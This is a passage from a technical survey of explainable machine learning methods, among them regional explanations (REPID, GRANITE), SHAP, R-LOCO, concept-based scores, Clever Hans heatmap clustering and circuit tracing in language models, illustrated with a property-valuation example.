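The constant $g_0$ is the average prediction. The main effect $g_j$ is the partial dependence of feature $j$ minus that constant. The interaction $g_{jk}$ is the joint partial dependence of features $j$ and $k$ minus the constant and both main effects, and interactions among more features are defined the same way. If the features are independent, every effect averages to zero and the decomposition is unique.

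Suppose 40 per cent of the town's lots are at least 10,000 square feet, both inside and outside the zone. The $50,000 step then breaks down as follows.

| House | Constant | Lot size | Zone | Interaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large lot, in the zone | $6,000 | $9,000 | $14,000 | $21,000 | $50,000 |
| Large lot, outside | $6,000 | $9,000 | −$6,000 | −$9,000 | $0 |
| Small lot, in the zone | $6,000 | −$6,000 | $14,000 | −$14,000 | $0 |
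| Small lot, outside | $6,000 | −$6,000 | −$6,000 | $6,000 | $0 |

Moving from a small lot to a large one raises the main effect by $15,000, which is the step in the partial dependence curve. The interaction adds another $35,000 inside the zone and subtracts $15,000 outside it. These amounts depend on the houses as well as the model. If the zone grew to cover 60 per cent of the town, the average step would double even though the model had not changed.

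The H-statistic, a common measure of interactions, is the share of the variation in predictions that main effects leave unexplained. It can rank interactions wrongly, because a small main effect makes the share larger. In a simulation in *REPID* (Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio, 2022), one interaction was twice as strong as another, but the H-statistic was close to 1 for both. Even with a correct ranking, the homeowner would not know what happens on each side of the zone's boundary.

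### From clusters of curves to a tree

Britton proposed "regional explanations", which describe groups of cases that the model treats alike. His method, VINE, takes the ICE curves for one feature and clusters those with similar slopes. It then finds the single split, such as "weekend", that best describes each cluster, and merges clusters with similar splits. For bike rentals, it might find that temperature raises demand on weekends but matters less on weekdays.

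Finding the clusters first and the rules afterwards can fail because a cluster may have no simple rule that describes it. Someone also has to choose the number of clusters. When Herbinger and colleagues asked VINE for five clusters on simulated data, merging reduced them to three, and two still contained curves with clearly different shapes.

Their own method, REPID, searches for the rules directly. It grows a decision tree whose splits make the ICE curves within each group as similar as possible. For a group $N$ and trial values $t_1,\dots,t_m$, it minimises

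$$R(N)=\sum_{k=1}^m\sum_{i\in N}\Bigl(\hat f_j^{(i),c}(t_k)-\text{PD}^{c}_{j\mid N}(t_k)\Bigr)^2,$$

where the superscript $c$ means that each curve has had its own average subtracted, and $\text{PD}_{j\mid N}$ is the average curve within the group. Herbinger and colleagues prove that this spread depends only on interactions involving feature $j$. However strong or curved a main effect is, it adds nothing. In the town, a split on zone removes the spread entirely and leaves one average curve with a $50,000 step and one that is flat.

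One test of REPID used a random forest fitted to simulated data in which the slope for $x_2$ was $-8$, 0, 8 or 16, depending on $x_1$ and $x_3$. The tree split first on $x_3$, which had the stronger influence, and then on $x_1$, reducing the spread in the curves for $x_2$ by 97.5 per cent. Another test used real data, with a forest that predicted survival on the Titanic. Splits on sex, class, fare and port of embarkation removed 64 per cent of the spread in the curves for age. The predicted chance of survival fell steeply between childhood and adulthood for men in the middle and lower classes, but hardly depended on age for women in the upper classes.

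REPID handles one feature at a time, so the regions for lot size will usually differ from those for living area. An office with ten features could end up dividing the same town in ten different ways. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) introduces GADGET, which adds up the spread over all the features, or a chosen few, and grows a single tree. GADGET also works with accumulated local effects and SHAP values.

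*Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations* (Laberge, Batiste Pequignot and colleagues, 2024) grows a similar tree, called an FD-Tree, but does so because explanation methods often contradict one another. Of the practitioners interviewed for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84 per cent said they had run into such contradictions in their daily work. Laberge and colleagues trace them to differences in how methods treat interactions between features. Partial dependence and SHAP give more similar results inside a region with few interactions.

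### GRANITE: three choices behind every explanation

GRANITE, which Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) introduced in a paper of the same name, treats all these methods as special cases. It describes an explanation that scores individual features by three choices:

| Choice | Question | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | What replaces the features left out? | A fixed baseline value, values drawn from all the data (marginal), or values consistent with the known features (conditional) |
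| Behaviour | What does the explanation measure? | One prediction, the variance of predictions, or the model's accuracy |
| Interaction | How much of an interaction does each feature in it get? | None (pure), an equal share (partial), or all of it (full) |

Let $\nu(S)$ be the chosen measure when only the features in $S$ are known, and let $D$ be the set of all features. The pure effect of feature $i$, $\nu(\{i\})-\nu(\varnothing)$, is its effect when no other feature is known. The full effect, $\nu(D)-\nu(D\setminus\{i\})$, is its effect when all other features are known. The partial effect is the Shapley value used in SHAP.

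For a large lot in the zone, the pure effect of lot size is its main effect, $9,000. The full effect adds the whole interaction, giving $30,000, and the Shapley value adds half of it, giving $19,500. Each is correct by its own definition. If the office compares the house only with others in the zone, all three are $30,000, because zone no longer varies.

Herbinger and colleagues prove the general version of this result. If two explanations $\phi_a$ and $\phi_b$ share the same masking and behaviour, then

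$$\phi_a(i)-\phi_b(i)=\sum_{S\ni i,\;|S|\ge2}\bigl(w_a^S-w_b^S\bigr)\,\Delta(S),$$

where $\Delta(S)$ is the pure interaction among the features in $S$. The weight $w^S$ is 0 for pure effects, $1/|S|$ for partial effects and 1 for full effects. Main effects have dropped out, so the two explanations can differ only where there are interactions. A second theorem shows that explanations that differ only in masking disagree because of dependence between features.

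GRANITE therefore looks for regions $\Omega$ in which two chosen explanations disagree as little as possible:

$$R(\Omega)=\mathbb E_{x\in\Omega}\Bigl[\sum_{i}\bigl(\phi_{a\mid\Omega}(i)-\phi_{b\mid\Omega}(i)\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

It recalculates both explanations using only the data in the region. Another measure of distance, such as the absolute difference, can replace the square.

### A worked example

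Herbinger and colleagues illustrate both kinds of disagreement with the model

$$f(X)=3X_1X_2+X_3+2X_4 .$$

$X_1$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. $X_2$ and $X_3$ are each $-1$ or 1 with equal probability. $X_4$ follows a normal distribution with mean $X_3$ and variance 1, so $X_3$ and $X_4$ are correlated.

With marginal masking, the effect of $X_1$ depends on how much of the interaction it gets.

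| Effect of $X_1$ | All data | Where $X_2=1$ | Where $X_2=-1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | 0 | $3x_1$ | $-3x_1$ |
| Partial | $1.5x_1x_2$ | $3x_1$ | $-3x_1$ |
| Full | $3x_1x_2$ | $3x_1$ | $-3x_1$ |

Someone who relied on the pure effect over all the data would conclude that $X_1$ doesn't matter. Splitting the data on $X_2$ makes the three explanations identical.

The disagreement measure leads to this split. Over all the data, the full and pure effects of $X_1$ differ by $3x_1x_2$, and so do those of $X_2$. Each squared difference averages 9, and $X_3$ and $X_4$ contribute nothing, so the total disagreement is 18. A split on $X_2$ reduces this total to zero. A split at $X_1=0$ would leave an average of about 6.5 on each side, and a split on $X_3$ would not change the total.

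For $X_4$ the disagreement comes from masking. With marginal masking, its pure effect is $2x_4$. With conditional masking, a high $X_4$ also suggests that $X_3$ is 1, so the effect includes the expected value of $X_3$, which equals $\tanh(x_4)$. At $x_4=1$ the two effects are 2 and about 2.76. Both are valid, because the marginal effect describes how the model uses $X_4$ and the conditional effect also includes the information $X_4$ gives about $X_3$. After splitting on $X_3$, its value is known within each region, so $X_4$ gives no further information about it and the two effects agree. Removing both kinds of disagreement takes four regions, one for each combination of $X_2$ and $X_3$.

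### Growing the tree, and what it costs

GRANITE starts with $N$ inputs and $d$ features. For each feature, it combines every input's value of that feature with every other input's remaining features, and runs the model on the result. This gives $d$ tables of $N\times N$ predictions, which contain everything needed to calculate pure and full effects in any region. It then grows the tree:

1. Divide each feature's range into at most 40 bins and treat the edges between them as possible splits.
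2. For each possible split, use the stored tables to recalculate the two explanations on either side, and add up the disagreement.
3. Make the split with the lowest total, and repeat on each side.
4. Stop at the maximum depth, when a region has fewer than 40 inputs, or when its disagreement is below 0.05.
5. Work back up the tree and undo any split that did not reduce the disagreement by at least 0.05 for each region it added.

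These numbers are the default settings, which also require at least 20 inputs in every region. Growing the tree takes time proportional to $2^{\text{depth}}d^2N^2B$, where $B$ is the number of bins. The tables of predictions require $dN^2$ runs of the model, or ten million for 1,000 houses and ten features. That took less than ten seconds in tests with up to 30 features, though the model being explained was simple and artificial.

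Memory is a tighter limit. With Cook County's 1.9 million parcels, each table would contain 3.6 trillion predictions, so an office would have to work with a sample. Herbinger and colleagues found that 1,000 inputs gave reasonable regions, but a sample that small can miss a small zone. If only 1 per cent of houses are in the zone where second dwellings are legal, the sample will include about ten of them, too few for GRANITE to make a region. The office could sample more houses from any zone with its own planning rules.

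### Bike rentals

The main test used hourly bike rentals from 2011 and 2012, with ten features describing the time and weather. ICE and partial dependence curves differed most for hour, temperature, year and whether it was a working day. GRANITE reduced most of these differences by splitting the data into three regions based on working day and hour. Rentals peaked at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days. Every curve was flat in the early hours of working days, which the average over all the data had hidden.

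The table shows how much disagreement remained as the tree grew deeper, as a percentage of the disagreement without regions. The explained model is a set of boosted trees. GRANITE found the regions using training data, and the percentages come from separate test data.

| Explanations compared | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE and partial dependence curves | 30% | 12% | 4% |
| Feature importance with and without interactions | 42% | 16% | 6% |
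| Average curves with conditional and marginal masking | 36% | 16% | 11% |
| Permutation importance with conditional and marginal masking | 26% | 6% | 3% |

A neural network and a random forest gave similar figures. A tree of depth 3 has up to eight regions, so the remaining 4 per cent requires up to eight sets of curves.

In the last row, ordinary permutation importance ranked working day second among the ten features, but the conditional version gave it no importance because the day of the week and the holiday calendar already determine it. Inside the regions, both methods gave it none. Herbinger and colleagues point out that the feature still matters because it defines the regions. GLEAMS's ranking of features has the same problem. An office that reports importance by region should therefore also report the rules that define the regions.

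### When the effect changes gradually

Herbinger and colleagues acknowledge that GRANITE works best when effects change abruptly. It may need many regions when effects change smoothly. Suppose the prediction is $X_1X_2$, with both features spread evenly between $-1$ and 1. The slope for $X_1$ is then $x_2$, which varies continuously, so no finite number of regions removes the interaction.

The percentages can still look excellent. In this example, the squared disagreement between ICE and partial dependence curves is proportional to the variance of $X_1$ within the region times the variance of $X_2$. Halving the range of either feature cuts its variance to a quarter, so three levels of splits leave 25, 6 and 1.6 per cent. The bike rental figures fall no faster, so they alone are not evidence of abrupt changes. Better evidence is that working day is a yes-or-no feature and that the curves for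 working and non-working days have visibly different shapes.

Splitting on $X_1$ also reduces the disagreement exactly as much as splitting on $X_2$, but only because $X_1$ then varies less within each region. The split doesn't show what changes the slope for $X_1$. A homeowner interested in lot size would learn more from regions defined by other features, so the office might do better to prohibit splits on lot size in that case.

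Another remedy is to keep pairwise interactions and remove only those among three or more features. With this setting, GRANITE split the bike data once, on working day, and the joint effect of hour and temperature could be plotted as a surface. For a simulated robot arm with eight joint angles, removing all interactions required eight regions and therefore 64 curves, but keeping pairwise interactions required only four regions. The joint effect of two of the angles changed sign between two of these regions.

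Laberge and Ahmad's *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping* avoids regions by putting interacting features into one group. It proves that explanations of groups disagree only because of interactions between groups. In the town, lot size and zone would form one group, which would add $50,000 for a large lot in the zone compared with any other combination. This explanation is simple and correct, but it doesn't give the owner a separate price for land.

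### Credit for a feature the model did not use

Regions also matter for judging a single SHAP value. Consider a model that switches between two features:

$$f(X)=\begin{cases}X_1 & \text{if } X_3\le0,\\ X_2 & \text{if } X_3>0.\end{cases}$$

The features are independent, $X_1$ and $X_2$ have mean zero, and both sides of the switch are equally likely. At the input $(1,1,-1)$ the model outputs $X_1$, which is 1, and small changes to $X_2$ have no effect.

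Before SHAP reveals any features, the expected prediction is 0. Once $X_2=1$ is known, it is 0.5, because there is an even chance that the model will use $X_2$. Once $X_3=-1$ is known as well, it falls back to 0. The six possible orders give these credits:

| Order | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
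| 3, 1, 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |

A quarter of the credit goes to a feature the model did not use for this input, and none goes to the switch that made that feature irrelevant. The switch's zero is partly due to the choice of input. At $(1,-1,-1)$, where flipping the switch would change the output from 1 to $-1$, the values are 0.75 for the feature the model uses, $-0.25$ for the unused feature and 0.5 for the switch.

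Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, prove that this happens in general. Their theorem covers any model that divides the inputs into boxes and applies a separate linear equation in each, provided the features are independent. For a feature $l$ that plays no part in defining the boxes, their formula reduces to

$$\phi_l=\bigl(x_l-\mathbb E[X_l]\bigr)\sum_k a_{l,k}\,q_k(x),$$

where $a_{l,k}$ is the feature's slope in box $k$. The factor $q_k(x)$ is the chance that the input would appear to be in box $k$, averaged over the orders, at the moment $l$ is revealed. It is usually positive even for boxes that do not contain the input, so their slopes affect the result. In the example, $q$ is 0.75 for the side in use and 0.25 for the other.

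Suppose a model adds $40,000 to a house's valuation for a swimming pool in one suburb and nothing for a pool elsewhere. That suburb contains a fifth of the houses, and a tenth of all houses have pools. A house with a pool in another suburb then gets a SHAP value of $3,600 for the pool. Filling in the pool would not change the prediction, so the owner would be wrong to think that doing so would lower the valuation by $3,600.

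Amoukou and Brunel argue that a sound local method should give no credit to a feature that neither affects the output nor depends statistically on one that does. They conclude that Shapley values can give credit to features that are irrelevant both locally and globally. The claim about global irrelevance is misleading, because they call a feature globally important only if it helps define the boxes. As the formula shows, a feature that has a slope of zero in every box and doesn't help define them gets a Shapley value of zero. The pool affects the model's predictions for other houses, but not for this one.

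One can defend SHAP because it measures how each feature moves the prediction away from the average over all inputs, rather than which features the model uses near the input being explained. Someone who knows only that a house has a pool should expect a higher valuation, and SHAP gives the pool some credit for that. The functional ANOVA decomposition leads to the same result. In the example with the switch, $X_2$ has a main effect of 0.5 and an interaction with the switch of $-0.5$. Half the interaction goes to each feature, which leaves $X_2$ with 0.25.

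This defence is sound, but it doesn't justify showing the $3,600 to a homeowner without explanation. The owner and the office both know which suburb the house is in, and few owners would want an average over different assumptions about what is known. Comparing the house only with others in the same suburb gives the pool a SHAP value of zero. In the switch example, comparing a point with $X_3\le0$ only with others on that side gives values of 1, 0 and 0. These values leave out the effect of being in that suburb or on that side, so the office would need to report the suburb's effect separately.

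### R-LOCO: grouping inputs by which features matter

R-LOCO, Amoukou and Brunel's alternative, builds on a global method called LOCO, short for leave out covariates. LOCO fits one model $\hat f_0$ with all the features and another, $\hat f_{-j}$, without feature $j$, and measures how much worse the second one predicts. With squared error, the importance of feature $j$ for a single case is

$$\Delta_j(x,y)=\frac{(y-\hat f_{-j}(x))^2-(y-\hat f_0(x))^2}{\sigma^2},$$

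where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the outcome. LOCO averages this over all the data. R-LOCO instead gives each case a list of its $\Delta_j$ values, clusters cases with similar lists, and averages within each cluster. Every case in a cluster gets the same explanation.

In the example with the switch, when $X_3\le0$, $\Delta_1$ is proportional to $x_1^2$, $\Delta_2$ is zero and $\Delta_3$ is proportional to $(x_1-x_2)^2/4$. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ have equal variances and the clusters match the two sides of the switch, the shares of importance are two-thirds for $X_1$, zero for $X_2$ and one-third for the switch. These shares are closer to how the model works on that side than 0.75, 0.25 and 0. But they have no sign, so they don't show whether a feature raised or lowered the price. They are also averages, so the switch gets one-third even at $(1,1,-1)$, where flipping it would change nothing.

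Amoukou and Brunel prove that if a cluster lies entirely inside one box, its importance scores depend only on the linear equation in that box. If some cases come from other boxes, the error grows in proportion to their share. The proof covers features that don't define the boxes. The result does not hold for the switch itself, since its score above includes $x_2$, which the model uses only on the other side.

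R-LOCO was tested on three artificial models. The first outputs $X_1+X_2$ if $X_6\le0$ and $X_3+X_4$ otherwise. The second switches between sums of curved effects, and the third includes products of features and has two switches. The table gives the share of locally used features that each method ranked at the top, excluding features that act as switches, such as $X_6$.

| Method | Linear | Curved | Products |
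|---|---|---|---|
| R-LOCO | 97% | 86% | 67% |
| R-LOCO, given the true regions | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| R-LOCO, clustering the inputs themselves | 89% | 74% | 65% |
| LOCO | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Shapley values | 41% | 30% | 44% |
| LIME | 53% | 43% | 44% |

The 41 per cent for Shapley values is hard to reconcile with the theorem. In the linear model, the Shapley value of a used feature is 0.75 times the feature's value, and that of an unused one is 0.25 times. All feature values are spread evenly between $-1$ and 1, so an unused feature can outrank a used one only if its value is more than three times as far from zero. Exact Shapley values should therefore find about 80 per cent of the used features. R-LOCO would still score higher, but by a much smaller margin. The test also measures how well a method identifies the features in use, which R-LOCO is designed to do and SHAP is not.

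Clustering by importance clearly helped on the first two models. For the linear model, a tree fitted to these clusters split first at $X_6=0$, the true boundary, whereas a tree fitted to clusters of the inputs split first on $X_5, which the model ignores. The number of clusters mattered little for the linear model, where any number from two to 20 found at least 96 per cent of the used features.

Importance scores can also hide a boundary. If the model is $X_2$ when $X_1\ge0$ and $-X_2$ otherwise, both features have a score proportional to $x_2^2$ on both sides, so clustering the scores cannot separate the two sides. Amoukou and Brunel suggest adding the signed differences $f(x)-f_{-j}(x)$ to each input's list of scores. This works if $X_2$ is always positive, but not if it takes both signs. For example, the inputs $(-1,\,0.5)$ and $(1,\,-0.5)$ are on opposite sides, but both have the list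 0.25, 0.25, $-0.5$, $-0.5$. REPID and GRANITE can separate the two sides because the ICE curves for $X_2$ rise on one side and fall on the other.

On real data, Amoukou and Brunel set the features that each method ranked highest to zero and measured how much the error of an XGBoost model grew. On the Diabetes data, the error grew most with R-LOCO's features. On California house prices, R-LOCO was best for the top three features, and FD-Trees were slightly better after that. R-LOCO defines importance as the increase in error without a feature, which is close to what this test measures, so the test probably favours it. Clustering SHAP values did no better than ordinary SHAP.

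R-LOCO took about 34 seconds to prepare on the California data and then 0.03 seconds to explain the test cases, compared with 21 seconds for SHAP and 35 for LIME. Explaining a new case is fast because the method only has to assign it to a cluster. That assignment can go wrong because the clusters group cases by importance scores, while the assignment uses ordinary distance between inputs, and two houses with similar scores may be far apart. The published rule also adds up the distances to a cluster's members instead of averaging them, which biases the assignment toward small clusters.

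### Using regions to check one house

For a homeowner who wants an amount in dollars, GRANITE's regions are more useful than R-LOCO's clusters because they have explicit rules and the curves inside them show the direction and size of the effect. Before sending the owner of the 9,900-square-foot lot a slope from MAPLE, the office could look up the lot's region and plot the region's average curve with the house's own ICE curve. If the house is inside the zone, both curves would step up 100 square feet from the lot's current size. Otherwise, both would be flat, and any alarm from the skewed neighbours would be false for this owner.

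If the two curves differ by more than an agreed amount, the office should use the house's own curve and treat the region as too coarse. This would also guard against splits that arise by chance, since a slightly different sample of houses can produce a different tree.

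## Combining local and global explanations in neural networks

Lot size means the same thing for every house, so an assessor's office can compare its effect on one price with its effect across a region. But the pixel at the centre of a photograph may show a sail in one picture and a horse's ear in the next. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a neural network that recognises ships. Heatmaps of the pixels the network relied on picked out sails in some pictures and a bow or wheelhouse in others, but their average showed only that ships tend to be in the middle of the picture.

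Words have a similar problem, because their effect depends on the words around them. Many methods for images and text therefore explain predictions through concepts, such as stripes, or through the network's internal components. The same concept or component can appear in many predictions, so researchers can test whether local and global explanations agree.

### Clustering heatmaps to find a shortcut

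Lapuschkin and colleagues made their heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts with the network's output and passes it back through the layers, dividing each neuron's share among the neurons that fed into it:

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{k}z_{kj}}\,R_j ,$$

where $R_i$ is the share of neuron $i$ and $z_{ij}$ is its contribution to neuron $j$ in the next layer. The scores that reach the pixels add up to the output.

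A person can't inspect thousands of heatmaps, so the researchers developed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy. It shrinks the heatmaps to a common size and clusters similar ones, and a person then looks at each cluster. SpRAy found four clusters for one classifier's "horse" pictures. The classifier relied on the horse and rider in one cluster, on hurdles and other riding equipment in another, and on a corner tag naming the picture's source in the remaining two.

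About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. Cutting it out weakened the classifier's prediction, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse". That classifier used an older technique, and a neural network trained on the same pictures ignored the tag. But SpRAy showed that the network used another shortcut, recognising aeroplanes partly by the padding at the picture's edges, which was usually plain blue. The researchers had missed this when they inspected heatmaps from all 20 classes by eye.

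The tag produced two clusters because it appears in different places in portrait and landscape pictures, and a heatmap records only position. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, a 2019 extension of SpRAy, scores how clearly the clusters in each class separate, to show which classes to inspect first. Someone still has to decide whether a cluster is a shortcut, since hurdles can form a cluster as distinct as the tag's. The experiments with the Ferrari and the padding are better evidence of a shortcut than the clusters, because they show the effect of changing the suspected cause.

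### One score for a picture and for a class

*Best of both worlds* (Schrouff, Baur and colleagues, 2021) measures how much a concept contributes wherever it appears in the picture. Its score combines two earlier methods.

The first, integrated gradients, compares an input with an uninformative baseline, such as a black image. It moves from the baseline to the input in small steps, averages each feature's slope along the way, and multiplies that average by the feature's total change. This can reveal an effect that isn't visible from the slope at the input alone. On the earlier S-curve, where the predicted price rises by $50,000 around a lot size of 10,000 square feet, the slope at 10,200 square feet is only about 11 cents per square foot. From a baseline of 9,800 square feet, integrated gradients attributes nearly all of the $50,000 to lot size.

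The second method represents a concept as a direction inside the network. Researchers find the direction for stripes by running striped pictures and other pictures through the network and training a linear classifier to separate the two groups by the activity in one layer. The concept activation vector $v$ has length 1 and is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. The original method, TCAV, takes the pictures of a class and reports the share for which a small step along $v$ would raise the network's score for that class. This share does not reflect the size of the effect, so a concept that raised every score by a negligible amount would get the maximum, 1.

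Schrouff and colleagues keep the size. If $a$ is the layer's activity for the input, $a'$ its activity for the baseline, and $h$ the function that turns this activity into the predicted probability of the class, their integrated conceptual sensitivity (ICS) is

$$\text{ICS}=(a-a')^{\top}v\int_0^1\nabla h\bigl(a'+t(a-a')\bigr)^{\top}v\;dt .$$

One choice of baseline is the input's own activity with some of the concept subtracted, $a'=a-\lambda v$. The formula then reduces to $h(a)-h(a')$. If the network gives a picture a 90 per cent probability of being a zebra, and 40 per cent after we subtract stripes, stripes have a local score of 0.5. The global score is the average of these local scores over many zebra pictures, so the two are directly comparable. In one example, stripes mattered more and resemblance to a horse mattered less when the zebra was close to the camera.

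The researchers tested ICS on artificial pictures for which they knew which concepts were relevant. One network learned to distinguish vertical from horizontal bars, and the bars' colour was irrelevant. TCAV nevertheless found colour significant in two of the network's three layers. ICS gave colour a score close to zero, and gave orientation about 0.5 for vertical bars and −0.5 for horizontal ones. It also separated relevant from irrelevant concepts when the pictures showed objects pasted onto random scenes.

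These results depend on finding a good vector for the concept. When the researchers cut the number of concept pictures per neuron from 30 to 0.1, the contrast between relevant and irrelevant concepts fell from 45 to 15 per cent. A score of zero can therefore mean that the vector is poor. For pictures of basketball, TCAV gave perceived race a score of 0.91, but ICS found no effect beyond chance. The classifier used to find the race vector was only 75 per cent accurate, compared with about 99 per cent for concepts such as the ball. Schrouff and colleagues rightly caution that their result doesn't prove the network is unbiased.

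They also ran a user study in which 78 machine-learning researchers and practitioners looked at 40 pictures and guessed whether a network would label each one "zebra". The table shows how often the participants were right.

| Explanation | All pictures | Network agreed with people | People disagreed among themselves | Network was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 66% | 65% | 68% |
| Global | 65% | 66% | 58% | 68% |
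| Local and global | 82% | 84% | 72% | 74% |

(The overall figures in the first and last rows are a little higher than the other columns imply, but the gap between the groups is about the same either way.)

Showing participants local and global explanations together helped a lot, while global explanations alone didn't help. However, no group saw only local explanations, so the benefit may have come entirely from those. Some participants did report using the global scores to decide how much weight to give the local explanations.

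The local scores may also have revealed the answer. If a network gives a picture almost no chance of being a zebra, the concepts have hardly any probability to account for, so every score is near zero, as happened with a picture of a cross between a zebra and a donkey. Participants could have learned to answer "yes" whenever the scores were high, without understanding the network any better. For pictures that the network got wrong, where an explanation would be most useful, the improvement was not statistically significant.

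### Flagging unusual predictions

With ICS, a person has to compare the local scores with the global ones. *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2023) automates this comparison with prototypical concept-based explanations (PCX). PCX is the closest equivalent for neural networks to MAPLE's neighbour check.

PCX treats each neuron in a layer as a concept and illustrates it with pictures in which that neuron mattered most. Relevance propagation gives each concept's contribution to a prediction, and PCX collects these contributions in a vector $\nu$. For each class, it fits a mixture of bell-shaped clusters to the vectors from the training pictures:

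$$p(\nu)=\sum_i\lambda_i\,\mathcal N(\nu;\,\mu_i,\Sigma_i),$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the share of cluster $i$, $\mu_i$ its centre and $\Sigma_i$ its spread. Each centre is a prototype, a typical way for the network to recognise the class, and the nearest training picture serves as an example of it. PCX therefore provides examples as well as local and global explanations.

For a new prediction, $\log p(\nu)$ measures how typical its use of concepts is, and $\nu-\mu_i$ shows which concepts the network used more or less than normal. Suppose a flamingo prototype has contributions of 0.5 from feathers, 0.3 from redness and 0.1 from water, and each varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. A pale flamingo in a lake might have contributions of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.3. Redness and water are then each two standard deviations from normal, which lowers the log-likelihood by $\tfrac12(2^2+2^2)=4$.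 A user would see a warning that the prediction used redness less than normal and water more.

Dreyer and colleagues tested the warnings by mixing in pictures from related animal classes. They measured how often such an outlier was rated more unusual than an ordinary picture. Random guessing would score 50 per cent, and PCX scored between 71 and 83 per cent, depending on the network. Using the neurons' raw activity instead of their contributions gave scores between 54 and 61 per cent. For networks trained on birds and shown unrelated pictures, PCX averaged 98 per cent, and a simple check of the network's confidence averaged 92 per cent. On two other datasets, an existing method that does not explain its warnings did slightly better than PCX.

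These experiments show that PCX can detect unfamiliar pictures, which is different from detecting a misleading explanation. If relevance propagation made the same error in scoring a concept's relevance for every picture, the prototypes would contain that error too, and no prediction would look unusual.

A typical prediction can also be wrong. Dreyer and colleagues inspected the prototype for the class "carton" and found that its most important concept was a Chinese watermark, so a picture with the watermark would pass the check. Similarly, a network that associated blur with the class "Windsor tie" treated a blurry, unrelated picture as an ordinary tie.

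The number of prototypes also affects which predictions PCX flags. With few prototypes, it flagged pictures of cats in cartons as unusual, which showed that the network was using the cats as evidence for a carton. With more prototypes, these pictures had their own prototype, so they would no longer trigger a warning. PCX is most useful if someone inspects the prototypes first and then uses them to screen new predictions.

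*Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management* (2026) applied PCX to a network that finds cars in images. The network mistook a window on a roof for a white car, and PCX flagged the prediction because the concept "white vehicle side windows" contributed far more than usual. This single case doesn't show how often PCX would catch such mistakes.

### Tracing one prompt through a language model

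A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its attention heads move information between tokens, and its MLP blocks process the information at each token. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, explains how these parts produce the answer to a single prompt.

Ameisen and colleagues consider neurons poor units of analysis because many respond to several unrelated things. They instead train a replacement for the MLP blocks, built from millions of "features". Many features have a recognisable meaning, and only a few are active on any input. In an 18-layer model, the largest replacement predicted the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. To study one prompt, they therefore add corrections that make the replacement's outputs match the original's exactly, and hold the attention patterns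 fixed.

The result is an attribution graph, in which the arrow from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the strength

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of $s$ and $w_{s\to t}$ is the weight of the connection on that prompt. One graph explains how the model completed an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group" with "DAG". Features for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activated features for their first letters, and these activated a feature for "DAG".

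The corrections guarantee the exact match, so it is not evidence that the graph is right. Ameisen and colleagues tested the graphs by changing the activity of features. One layer later, the effects in the corrected replacement and the original model had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction. Errors accumulated over more layers. Like the slope of a curve, a graph describes the model near one input and becomes less accurate as the input changes.

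The replacement also offers a possible global explanation, because part of each connection is the same for every prompt. Ameisen and colleagues call this part the virtual weight, $V_{st}$. But they found that many of the largest virtual weights connect features with no apparent relation. Some features never occur together, so a large weight between them has no effect on real text. The researchers tried to filter these out by taking account of how often features are active together:

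$$V^{\text{TWERA}}_{st}=\frac{\mathbb E[a_s a_t]}{\mathbb E[a_t]}\,V_{st}.$$

The formula multiplies the virtual weight between two features by the source's average activity when the target is active. This average gives more weight to occasions when the target is more active. A virtual weight of 5 becomes zero if the features never occur together, and a virtual weight of 1 becomes 2 if the source's average activity is 2. More of the remaining connections made sense, but the formula can promote connections with very small virtual weights. It also hides inhibition, since a feature that always suppresses another never occurs with it.

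Restricting the analysis to one kind of task worked better. Ameisen and colleagues kept only the features that were active on at least ten of 10,000 addition prompts. Most connections between these features were interpretable. For example, features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" both fed features for numbers ending in 5. This explanation covers one region of inputs, like the curves for houses in one zone. Outside such regions, they found connections that hold across prompts "rather difficult to understand". The virtual weights also omit the influence that attention heads carry between tokens.

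Features may be less general than their labels. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but found none. Someone who saw only one graph might label a feature "say 'during'" and expect it to be active whenever the model produced that word.

### Do explanations of single prompts have parts in common?

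A circuit is a small set of a model's parts that accounts for a particular behaviour. Many studies extract one circuit from a collection of prompts and treat it as a global explanation of the task. Several papers from 2026 test this assumption by examining the circuits for individual prompts or narrower groups of prompts.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted a circuit for each of 1,000 examples of six tasks in five models. Each circuit consisted of the highest-scoring 10 per cent of parts. They defined the task's circuit $S$ as the parts that appeared in at least half of the examples' circuits $C_i$, and calculated

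$$\text{reuse}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{|S\cap C_i|}{|C_i|}.$$

When the circuits were made up of attention heads and MLP blocks, median reuse was 88.6 per cent, so the task's circuit contained most of a typical example's circuit. Median reuse was 3.9 per cent when the circuits were made up of individual neurons.

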